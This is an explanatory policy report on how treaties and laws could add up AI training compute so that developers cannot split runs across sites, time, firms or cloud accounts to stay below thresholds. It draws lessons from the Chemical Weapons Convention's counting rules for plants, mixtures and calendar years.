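# Aggregation Rules Against Splitting AI Training Below Treaty Thresholds

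## Compute thresholds and how splitting defeats them

An aggregation rule is a clause in a law or treaty that lists which separate amounts count together toward a legal limit. Tax codes and arms control treaties contain such clauses because a limit gives people a reason to split an amount into smaller pieces. In AI governance, the amount is usually the computation used to train a model. The limit is a compute threshold, which is an amount or rate of computation above which a duty or ban applies.

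Several groups have drafted treaties based on compute thresholds, but none is in force. In October 2026 the European Union was still seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had signed an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, a weaker measure than a cap on training. The existing examples therefore come from national and EU laws, which use the same kind of threshold to trigger milder duties.

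### Training compute

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. For each piece of training text, computers calculate the model's prediction, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication of floating-point numbers, so the unit of measurement is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.

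For ordinary language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, which rarely matter when the thresholds under discussion are a factor of ten apart.

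For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Its developer trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure, 3 × 10^24. It is the most detailed of the draft treaties and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability.

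The same total can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the running time. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second at half (16-bit) precision. Sixteen H100s running continuously at that speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 would take 730 days, the figure given in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, so they would take longer at that precision. Having both methods is useful to a treaty because a developer knows the parameters and tokens, while an inspector can count chips.

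Number formats complicate the count. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and a developer could lower the reported total by choosing a favourable unit. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the operations performed or their half-precision equivalent, whichever is higher.

MIRI's researchers would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and by then, MIRI argues, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Training compute can be estimated before training starts, and it rises roughly with capability.

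Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, because better algorithms and data yield a stronger model from the same computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, 10^25 FLOP two years from now would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today. To keep covering the same capabilities, drafters have to keep lowering the threshold, which brings more ordinary training under any rule that adds up split runs.

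### Totals and rates

A threshold on total FLOP applies to a model or a training run. A threshold on FLOP/s applies to a cluster, meaning a set of chips that can work together, even if no one is training anything on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such treaties could be enforced, lists both types among the proposals it compares.

Some drafters use a limit on computing rate to protect the limit on total training compute. Scher and colleagues measure chip capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing rate of a single H100. Any set of chips above 16 units is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. A developer could still train a model on 16 units outside these facilities, but would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins. MIRI thinks a run of that length "might be detected",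 but admits that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

The table compares the thresholds in existing law with those in the four treaty proposals for which Koopmanschap and Barten found numbers. Besides the MIRI draft, the proposals are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

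| Law or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Total training compute (FLOP) | Rate of a cluster (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | in force | 10^25: presumption of systemic risk, extra duties | none |
| California SB 53 | in force | 10^26: transparency duties | none |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | enacted | 10^26: similar duties | none |
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked January 2025 | 10^26: reporting | 10^20: reporting |
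| Scher and colleagues | proposal | 10^22: monitoring; 10^24: ban | 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16): monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | proposal | 10^25: ban | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | proposal | 10^25: licence; 10^27: ban | 10^17: licence; 10^19: ban |
| Aguirre | proposal | 10^25: licence; 10^27: ban | 10^18: licence; 10^20: ban |

The revision of the Act left the European figure unchanged. This disappointed the technology lobby group CCIA, which had complained to Euronews (2025) that the proposed revision failed to raise an "outdated" threshold. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review noted that the duties for the largest general-purpose models continue on their original timetable. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a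 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people.

California's threshold also still stands, though it is due for review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10^26 threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

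Treaty drafters agree much less. The bans in the table start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 in earlier drafts. The 10^21 figure came from a 2023 paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, but two years later Miotti was the lead author of a plan that set its ban at 10^27. An aggregation rule therefore has to work at whatever threshold negotiators choose.

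Dividing a limit on total compute by the matching rate limit gives the time one cluster needs to reach the total when running at the maximum permitted rate. For Aguirre's two bans, this is 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. For those of Miotti and colleagues, it is 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Four months is a short wait, so Aguirre's scheme has to rely mainly on the limit on totals. Two clusters that each stay within the rate limit and work efficiently on the same model would need half as long, so a rate threshold needs its own aggregation rule to determine when two sets of chips count as one.

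### Splitting

Splitting means dividing one training effort into parts that each fall under a threshold. The research literature also calls it compute structuring.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP and counts each run separately. A developer that wants a model requiring 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can split the training into three runs of 4 × 10^24 each, about the amount MIRI gives for the entire training of DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model. Each run uses 40 percent of the limit, so the developer complies with the rule as written, even though the model's total training compute is 20 percent over the limit.

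To keep each part within the limit, a developer must split a training run into at least as many parts as its total compute divided by the limit, rounded up. A model slightly over the limit takes two parts, one at ten times the limit takes ten, and one at a hundred times takes a hundred. Each extra part requires more coordination and brings more chances of discovery. Splitting is therefore easiest for developers who want to go slightly over the limit, and treaty drafters should expect those cases first.

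The three runs matter only because they contribute to the same model. If three universities each train an unrelated model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, they also use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no single model is trained with that much. So a rule can't simply add up all computation. It needs a test for which computation to count together, and designing that test is most of the difficulty.

A training effort can be divided along four lines:

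- **Sites.** Clusters in different places work on the same model at the same time, each below the size that triggers registration.
- **Time.** The developer trains for a while, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters from which training can continue) and resumes later in what it reports as a new run.
- **Firms.** Subsidiaries or partners each carry out a share of the training, and each reports only its own.
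- **Cloud customers.** The developer rents computing capacity through several accounts or from several companies, none of which knows the total.

A developer can split training across sites, time and legal entities at once. For example, a subsidiary in one country might continue training from a checkpoint that its parent company produced a year earlier in another. A rule that adds up compute across sites, but not across time or ownership, would not count the two stages together.

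Existing texts address parts of this problem. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds the compute used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run, which blocks the simplest way of splitting training over time. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids states from breaking up a covered cluster so that it no longer counts as one, and from rotating smaller stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Such clauses also require a way to check compliance. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of establishing whether someone had avoided a threshold by distributing training across reporting boundaries.

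Developers often split training for reasons other than evading a threshold, which makes aggregation rules harder to draft. They normally train a language model in stages, with a long first stage on general text and then shorter rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When hardware fails, engineers restart from the last checkpoint. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 on chips in several data centres, although it had no threshold to avoid.

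Many people also start with a model someone else has published. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. A student who adjusts one of these on a single machine adds almost nothing to its total training compute, but a rule that counted all the earlier training as the student's would put that small experiment over the ban threshold. The draft avoids this by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models.

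Splitting training for honest reasons can produce the same figures as splitting it to evade a threshold. A rule that requires proof of intent to evade would probably catch few cases, while one that adds up everything connected would also cover a lot of routine work. Drafters have to choose a point between the two for each of the four lines.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the main precedent because its drafters faced the same problem with chemicals. A company could avoid a duty to declare production above a certain tonnage by diluting the chemical in a mixture or spreading the work over several plants. Member states have applied the convention's counting rules to commercial factories for almost thirty years, long enough to reveal gaps in those rules.

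## How the Chemical Weapons Convention counts mixtures and plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into inks, plastics and pesticides, so companies may make and use these chemicals for peaceful purposes as long as their governments declare the larger amounts each year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations and sends inspectors to some of the factories.

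The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and their closest precursors, which have almost no civilian use and fall under much stricter rules than the other two schedules. Part A of Schedule 2 contains BZ (an incapacitating drug), PFIB (a toxic gas that is a by-product of making fluoropolymers) and the Amiton family of nerve agents. Part B contains precursors such as thiodiglycol, from which chemists can make mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains 17 chemicals with large industrial uses, including phosgene and triethanolamine.

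The treaty also covers "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", here called "ordinary organic chemicals", which are nearly all other carbon compounds with a definite formula. Most are harmless, but a factory that makes them may have the equipment to make more dangerous chemicals.

### Plants and plant sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more production units. A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant site is a local group of one or more plants "under one operational control", including shared facilities such as offices, laboratories and warehouses.

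Plants therefore belong to the same site only if they are close together and have the same operator. Two factories at opposite ends of a country are separate sites even if one company runs both. The annex doesn't define "operational control" or give a maximum distance for "local".

A company could still put a subsidiary in charge of half its buildings and claim that it now had two sites. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a non-binding guide to the declaration forms that the organisation last revised in 2022, partly addresses this. Under its guidance, if a plant and its site have different operators, the government should explain why it hasn't declared the plant under a separate site. Britain's form has a space for the name of a subsidiary or subcontractor that runs a plant, so a change of operator doesn't automatically take the plant off the site.

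Companies also have trouble telling plants from units, which the OPCW handbook lists among the most common problems in declaring ordinary organic chemicals. Generally, a building with several equipment setups is one plant with several units, and several integrated buildings can also form one plant. Two production lines that each make 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical pass the 30-tonne declaration threshold if they are units of one plant, but may not if they are separate plants.

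### Thresholds

The treaty sets a declaration threshold for each category and usually a higher inspection threshold. The limits in the table come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the periods come from the OPCW handbook. "Plant" and "site" show whether the text applies the threshold to a plant or a site, although the wording for Schedules 2 and 3 is open to dispute.

| Chemical | Activity that counts | Declaration above | Inspection above | Calendar years that count |
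| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BZ (Schedule 2A) | production, processing, consumption | 1 kg, plant | 10 kg, plant | last three and next |
| Other Schedule 2A | same | 100 kg, plant | 1 tonne, plant | last three and next |
| Schedule 2B | same | 1 tonne, plant | 10 tonnes, plant | last three and next |
| Schedule 3 | production | 30 tonnes, plant | 200 tonnes, site | last and next |
| Ordinary organic chemicals | production by synthesis | 200 tonnes, site | 200 tonnes, site | last |
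| Those containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | production by synthesis | 30 tonnes of one chemical, plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical, plant | last |

Processing means a physical change such as purification or dilution, while consumption means converting the chemical into another one. A company compares each activity with the threshold separately. In *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which applies the treaty to American companies, describes a plant that produces 800 kg of thiodiglycol and consumes 300 kg in the same year. The plant does not have to file a declaration, because neither amount exceeds 1 tonne.

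Exceeding the inspection threshold makes a site eligible for inspection but doesn't guarantee one. For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemicals combined, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would get no more than eight. The OPCW selects sites at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site, and the selection excludes sites below the declaration threshold.

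### Four plants making 28 tonnes each

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations from sites "that comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. This could mean that at least one plant has to pass the threshold alone, or that the plants can pass it together. If a site has four plants that each make 28 tonnes of the same chemical in a year, it would have to make a declaration only under the second reading, because together they make 112 tonnes.

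If a single plant has to pass the declaration threshold on its own, this site owes no declaration. Routine inspections take place only at declared sites, so the 200-tonne inspection threshold doesn't help, even though it applies to the site's total. A company could run eight of these plants and make 224 tonnes without facing a routine inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for ordinary organic chemicals doesn't have this gap, because it counts everything the site synthesises. A site with four plants making 60 tonnes each has a total of 240 tonnes, so it must be declared and may be inspected. The threshold is high, at 200 tonnes, so a site making 112 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals would also not have to be declared. A site making 224 tonnes would, even though a site making the same amount of a chemical from the weapons schedules might not.

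Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have both a plant threshold and a site threshold. Many nerve agents contain these elements, so a single plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical triggers a declaration. If every plant stays at 28 tonnes, the amounts still count toward the site's 200-tonne total for unscheduled chemicals, which excludes Schedule 3 chemicals, and eight plants would exceed it. Combining a low plant threshold with a higher site threshold is the better model for a new treaty, because dividing the work among plants can avoid only the lower one.

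The OPCW handbook leaves the Schedule 3 rule ambiguous. Its summary table refers to "a plant or plant(s)" with production above the threshold. Its notes on Schedule 2, where the treaty has the same wording, are inconsistent. A chemical is declarable for past activities if it passed the threshold "in one or more plants at the plant site", but for planned activities it only has to pass the threshold "at the plant site". Read literally, the notes might require a site to declare its plan for next year but not the same work once it is done.

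Another note covers Schedule 2 sites where several plants together pass the inspection threshold but none does alone. For example, two plants might each process 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is enough to require a declaration from each but below the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. The OPCW wants governments to point out such cases in a cover letter or comment. This alerts its staff to them, but the note doesn't settle whether staff may inspect these sites.

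National authorities have had to choose an interpretation, and they disagree. Britain adds up production across the whole site. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), a site with three plants that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must declare all three, because the total is 40 tonnes. A site whose plants make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes does not have to declare any of them. The four plants making 28 tonnes each would therefore have to be declared in Britain. The same method applies to Schedule 2A, so a site whose plants expect to make 20, 25 and 15 kg does not have to declare them, because its total is below 100 kg.

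The United States applies its thresholds to individual plants. Under the BIS rule for Schedule 2, a site must file a declaration only if at least one plant exceeded the threshold on its own. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* also uses the phrase "at one or more plants", so the four plants would probably not have to be declared. For chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, BIS tells companies to leave out of the total any plant that made less than 30 tonnes.

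The two methods can also give different amounts for sites that do declare. In an example from the OPCW handbook, one plant processes 5.24 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical and a pilot plant on the same site processes 139 kg. The correct declaration is 5.38 tonnes, because once a site has to declare, the small plant counts too. An American site with the same two plants would declare 5.24 tonnes, because BIS excludes plants that are individually below the threshold.

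So the gap exists in the United States but not in Britain, nearly thirty years after the treaty took effect. An explicit phrase such as "in total at all plants on the site" would have prevented this.

No country's site rule adds up production across separate sites. A British company that makes 28 tonnes of phosgene at each of four separate sites does not have to file a site declaration for any of them, because the form covers one site at a time. The treaty has no category for a company's total production. Only the national totals combine different sites, and they also combine all companies.

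### Mixtures

Manufacturers often sell a chemical as part of a mixture, and the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't want to require declarations for every product with a trace of a listed substance. The treaty therefore exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical, unless the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. It left member states to agree on the limits later.

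A company first checks the concentration of the listed chemical in each mixture. If it is at or below the low-concentration limit, nothing in the mixture counts. Otherwise, the company counts only the listed chemical, so 100 tonnes of a product with 40 percent triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes. The company then adds up the amounts that count.

This order matters, as two BIS examples show. One plant produces 800 kg of pure thiodiglycol plus 300 kg in a mixture at 32 percent concentration. The total is 1,100 kg, so the site must declare. A second plant processes the same two amounts, but its mixture is at 25 percent concentration, so the 300 kg is not counted. The total is 800 kg, and the site does not have to declare.

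Member states agreed in May 2000 that mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical need not be declared, whatever the quantity. A company could make 10,000 tonnes of a mixture with 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, which contains 3,000 tonnes of the chemical, without declaring any of it. It would have to declare 100 tonnes of a 31 percent mixture, which contains 31 tonnes. The treaty text mentions both ease of recovery and total weight, but the 30 percent rule depends only on concentration.

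The rule for Schedule 2A, from OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009), has three bands:

- At 1 percent or less, the mixture is exempt.
- Above 1 percent and up to 10 percent, it is exempt only if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold (10 kg for BZ, 1 tonne for the others).
- Above 10 percent, the normal declaration threshold applies (1 kg for BZ, 100 kg for the others).

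A plant that makes 15 tonnes of a mixture with 5 percent PFIB in a year makes 0.75 tonnes of PFIB. It doesn't have to declare this, because at that concentration the declaration threshold is 1 tonne instead of the normal 100 kg. If the plant makes 30 tonnes of the same mixture, it makes 1.5 tonnes of PFIB, so it has to declare and may also be inspected.

Britain applies a stricter rule than this, and the United States a looser one. The UK government applies the 100 kg threshold to any mixture with at least 1 percent of a Schedule 2A chemical. As of April 2026, the BIS regulation in the United States still exempts any mixture with less than 10 percent, whatever the quantity.

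| PFIB mixture made in a year | PFIB in it | OPCW decision of 2009 | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 tonnes at 0.8% | 0.12 tonnes | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| 15 tonnes at 5% | 0.75 tonnes | exempt | declare | exempt |
| 30 tonnes at 5% | 1.5 tonnes | declare | declare | exempt |
| 2 tonnes at 12% | 0.24 tonnes | declare | declare | declare |

The treaty partly protects against deliberate dilution. Processing includes dilution, so a plant that starts with pure thiodiglycol and dilutes it to 25 percent has processed the pure chemical and must count it. Britain explicitly applies its Schedule 2 limits to the concentration "at any point in the operation". For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a plant that buys the chemical and dilutes it need not declare it.

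A separate rule bars companies from selling countries outside the treaty any product with more than 10 percent of a Schedule 2B chemical, except packaged consumer goods. A 20 percent mixture is thus exempt from declaration at home but illegal to export to a non-member. Negotiators allowed more undeclared trade among members than with outsiders, and a compute treaty could make the same distinction.

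Members took more than twelve years to agree on the limits for Schedule 2A. The treaty entered into force in April 1997, and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board gave technical advice on the question in February 2001. In April 2008 a review conference noted "with concern" that members still hadn't resolved the issue. They adopted the guidelines in December 2009 and promised to put them into national law "as soon as practicable".

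Many were slow to do so, and a review conference in 2013 urged the remaining states to speed up. In July 2025 the OPCW sent members a questionnaire, the *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), asking whether they had put the limits into law and, if not, whether they expected to do so in 2026. Replies were due by the end of 2025. The questionnaire does not give the number of states that had complied, but the American regulation shows that at least one large member had not changed its rules by the following spring.

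The twelve-year delay shows the risk of leaving the numbers in an aggregation rule for later. In the meantime, each government chose its own limit for the companies in its country. A treaty that needs an exemption is safer with a strict default that applies until the members agree on something else.

### Calendar years

All the thresholds apply to calendar years. A plant could make 1.8 tonnes of thiodiglycol in two months, with 0.9 tonnes in December and 0.9 tonnes in January, without passing the 1-tonne threshold in either year, and it could repeat this every second winter.

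Schedule 2's three-year look-back doesn't close this gap. A site must declare if one of its plants passed the threshold in any of the last three calendar years, or expects to pass it in the next. But the company compares each year's amount with the threshold separately, so a plant can make 0.9 tonnes a year for three years, 2.7 tonnes in total, without the site having to declare.

The look-back keeps a site under observation after its activity falls. In an example from BIS, a plant makes more than 1 kg of BZ in 2002 and none in 2003 or 2004. The site still has to file a declaration for 2004, reporting zero production. Without this rule, a company could produce a large batch in one year and leave the system as soon as it had filed that year's declaration.

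Zeros are also useful because, when a site stops filing, the OPCW can't tell whether its production fell below the threshold or someone forgot the form. The handbook therefore recommends that governments at least list the sites that have dropped out. For ordinary organic chemicals, the OPCW assumes that a site without an update is operating as before. As a result, it sent inspectors to factories with nothing left to inspect, until most governments began replacing the whole list every year.

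Schedule 3 declarations cover only the previous year and the next year, without the three-year look-back in Schedule 2. For weapons production, which the treaty forbids, the rules for both schedules reach back much further. A state joining the treaty must declare every site that has made a chemical on either schedule for weapons since 1 January 1946, in any amount.

Governments must also declare companies' planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins, and any additional ones at least five days before they start. But the OPCW often learns of added activities only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection. This delay would be a serious weakness in a similar system for AI training, where a ban would have to work before the run is finished.

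### Intermediates and double counting

A plant may make a chemical such as phosgene and pipe it straight into the next reaction without storing it. The convention's members agreed in 2004 that this "captive use" counts as production. The rule covers intermediates, by-products and waste that a company makes and consumes within one manufacturing sequence, provided that they are stable enough to isolate, even if the company normally never isolates them.

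The captive-use rule prevents a manufacturer from avoiding declaration of a precursor by consuming it on the spot. Since no one weighs these chemicals, the company may calculate the amount from the reaction. This shows that a treaty can count something inspectors never see, if everyone accepts a calculation in place of a measurement. The American rules exclude "transient" intermediates but include the rest.

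Counting every step can overstate the total, because the same material may appear in it several times. The OPCW handbook has several rules to prevent this. When a plant purifies a chemical it made, the purification is part of production and doesn't count again as processing, but purification at a different plant counts as processing.

When a plant recycles a chemical, the company counts the initial amount plus whatever it adds during the year to replace losses. A plant that starts with 600 kg of a Schedule 2B chemical and adds 200 kg has consumed 800 kg, which is below the 1-tonne threshold, even if it recycles the same material twenty times.

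The rule for ordinary organic chemicals counts a chain of reactions differently depending on where it takes place. If one plant carries out all the steps, only the final product counts, or the last intermediate that meets the definition. If one plant makes an intermediate and another plant on the site turns it into a product, both amounts count. For example, a plant that makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and converts it into 110 tonnes of product has a total of 110 tonnes and does not have to declare. If two plants share the work, the total is 230 tonnes and the site has to declare. Dividing the work therefore makes the company worse off, as it should under an aggregation rule. But some ordinary two-plant operations also have to declare because the rule counts their material twice.

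### National totals

Each government also declares how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical its country produced, imported and exported during the year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it reports the amounts processed and consumed too. These totals include traders and individuals as well as factories, and they don't identify any company or shipment. The declaration thresholds are the same as for sites, but they apply to the national totals. If forty companies each import 0.8 tonnes of triethanolamine, the total is 32 tonnes, and their government must declare the imports.

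This works only if the government knows about the small amounts. The treaty lets each state decide how to collect its data, and Britain requires companies below the site threshold to report their figures for the national total. The UK government assures these companies that reporting doesn't automatically expose them to inspection, which removes one reason to hide small amounts.

The American rule for imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals is weaker. Companies have to report only if they individually exceed the threshold, and BIS adds up the reports it receives. If two companies each imported 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol, neither would have to report, and the national total would omit their 1.8 tonnes even though it is supposed to include all imports once they exceed 1 tonne. When a national total is compiled only from reports by companies above a threshold, activity can be kept out of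 it by splitting that activity among companies.

Members have never agreed on guidelines for national totals of Schedule 3 chemical production. Even the 112 tonnes from the four plants may be missing from the national figure, depending on how their government collects its data.

National totals allow one check, because each export from one member should match an import by another. OPCW staff compare the two and write to both governments when the figures differ. According to the OPCW handbook, errors in production figures are relatively infrequent, but mismatches between imports and exports are "a major issue" that members have tried to fix for years.

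Few of the known causes involve concealment. Some countries lack the laws they need to collect the data, and some traders and customs officers don't know about the duty to report. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments report it in different years. Other causes are clerical errors and confusion over units. Regulators make mistakes too. In one worked example, BIS gives the reporting threshold for Amiton as 1 kg, although its rule sets it at 100 kg.

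Different concentration limits cause mismatches too. Suppose a company ships 3 tonnes of a mixture with 8 percent PFIB to the United States. The exporting country reports 240 kg because it follows the OPCW guidelines, which don't apply the middle band's exemption to trade. The American importer doesn't report the shipment because the concentration is below 10 percent. The two countries' totals then disagree, even though both companies followed their national rules.

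Governments also disagreed about what an import was. In 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect, members adopted definitions based on physical movement across a border. Under these definitions, which remain voluntary, an importing country names the country that dispatched the goods, regardless of who made them or which countries they passed through.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because honest reporting already produces so many that an inspector would struggle to spot a deliberate one. A compute treaty that relied on reconciling national totals would have the same problem unless its members first agreed on definitions and reporting dates.

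### From chemicals to computation

Inspectors can check a company's chemical declaration against its physical stock. They can weigh a drum, take a sample and measure the concentration, and if the company has declared 20 tonnes but has 50 in its tanks, they can find the other 30. A training run leaves no stock of computation to measure, only the model's weights (also called parameters).

An inspector with a copy of a model's weights can count the parameters but can't read off the number of training tokens, which is also needed to estimate training compute. The treaty therefore has to rely on training records or on an estimate from the hardware. This resembles captive use, where companies calculate the amount of a chemical that nobody weighs. But because matter is conserved, a chemical engineer can check that calculation against the raw materials used and the product made. Inspectors have no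 equally firm way to check a training run's inputs against its result.

Unlike chemicals, weights can also be copied. A company that exports a tonne of thiodiglycol no longer has it, but a developer who sends a model abroad keeps the original, and any number of recipients can train their copies further. If ten companies start from the same model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, all of that training contributes to each of their ten models.

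The rule against double counting therefore can't carry over unchanged. A government should count the 10^24 FLOP once when it adds up the computation its country's chips performed in a year, but it would have to count them once for each of the ten models when it checks whether each model has passed a limit on training compute. A treaty with both kinds of total needs a separate rule for each.

The reason for adding quantities together also differs between chemicals and AI training. Batches of the same chemical from four plants can go into one tank at any time, even if the plants never planned to cooperate, which justifies adding up a site's total without asking about purpose. Four unrelated models don't combine into one with four times the training, so a data centre's total computation would be a poor guide to how much training any particular model has had.

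Several of the convention's solutions do transfer to AI. Its separate thresholds for declaration and inspection would let a treaty collect reports on many training runs and investigate only the largest. Combining a plant threshold with a site threshold would also work for clusters. The Schedule 2A rule offers a pattern for exempting small contributions to a model. A percentage limit alone could exempt too much, because 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run is already 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues begins.

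Other parts of the convention suit factories better than data centres. Schedule 2 stops counting a chemical three years after a company consumed it, which makes sense because the chemical is gone. But a model checkpoint retains the result of all its training, so a developer can resume training from one that is four years old. The concept of a plant site also suits chemical plants better, because plants on one site share pipes, tanks and staff, and distance makes cooperation slower and more expensive. Data centres can exchange the results of training over a network, so two clusters may work on the same model without any "local integration" between them.

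## Deciding what is counted: the run, the model or its lineage

A treaty that limits training compute has to define what the limit applies to. The three main options are a training run, a finished model and a model lineage. A training run is one continuous job on a set of chips. A finished model's total includes the FLOP from every stage of training that its developer gave it. A lineage's total also includes the FLOP used to train all the earlier models and checkpoints from which the weights descend, whoever trained them.

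The choice of what to count matters more than it did a few years ago. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining (the long first stage on general text) accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed at most a tenth of the total. Developers now rely heavily on later training and on data generated by other models, and regulators often don't count the compute used for either.

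### The single run

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts compute by training run. *Article IV*, a version of the clause on the If Anyone Builds It website, bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run (such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining) above 10^23 FLOP. Governments must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start, and the treaty's agency can then ask for checkpoints or order a pause.

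A limit on each training run is easy to apply. A developer can tell in advance whether a run is lawful without knowing the history of the weights, and an inspector has to examine only one job. The limit rarely covers training it wasn't meant to restrict. It can also cover training spread over several data centres, provided the treaty treats their joint work as one run.

The weakness of counting each run separately is that developers can split training over time. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, saves a checkpoint and starts a second run of the same size from it. The model's total is now 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the 10^24 limit for a training run. The second run is legal if it counts as a "training run", but it is nine times the 10^23 limit if it counts as a "post-training run". Article IV doesn't define either term, and the second run could plausibly be either.

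Drafters could define post-training as any training that starts from existing weights, but they would then need an exception for restarts after hardware failures. Without one, a run that crashed halfway to the limit could continue for only another 10^23 FLOP.

Even with that definition, the lower limit applies to each run separately. The developer could follow the first run with ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 and reach the same 1.8 × 10^24. It would have to report all ten, since each is above 10^22, and the agency might notice that each starts where the last one ended. To reach 10^24 without reporting anything, a developer would need more than a hundred runs.

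As written, the clause limits individual runs. Scher and colleagues may well have meant it to cover such a series too, since they describe their limit elsewhere as one on "total training FLOP". MIRI also concedes that the definition of the thresholds needs more work.

### The model with all its stages

California and the EU add up the compute used across a model's training stages. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the compute for the original run plus any the developer uses for later material changes. Two runs of 9 × 10^23 operations on the same model therefore count as 1.8 × 10^24, whatever the developer calls them.

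The EU's rule is similar but more detailed. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the European Commission interprets this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) later does to it as part of the same model. A comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model. Under the final version, a provider can't argue that a big enough update restarts the count.

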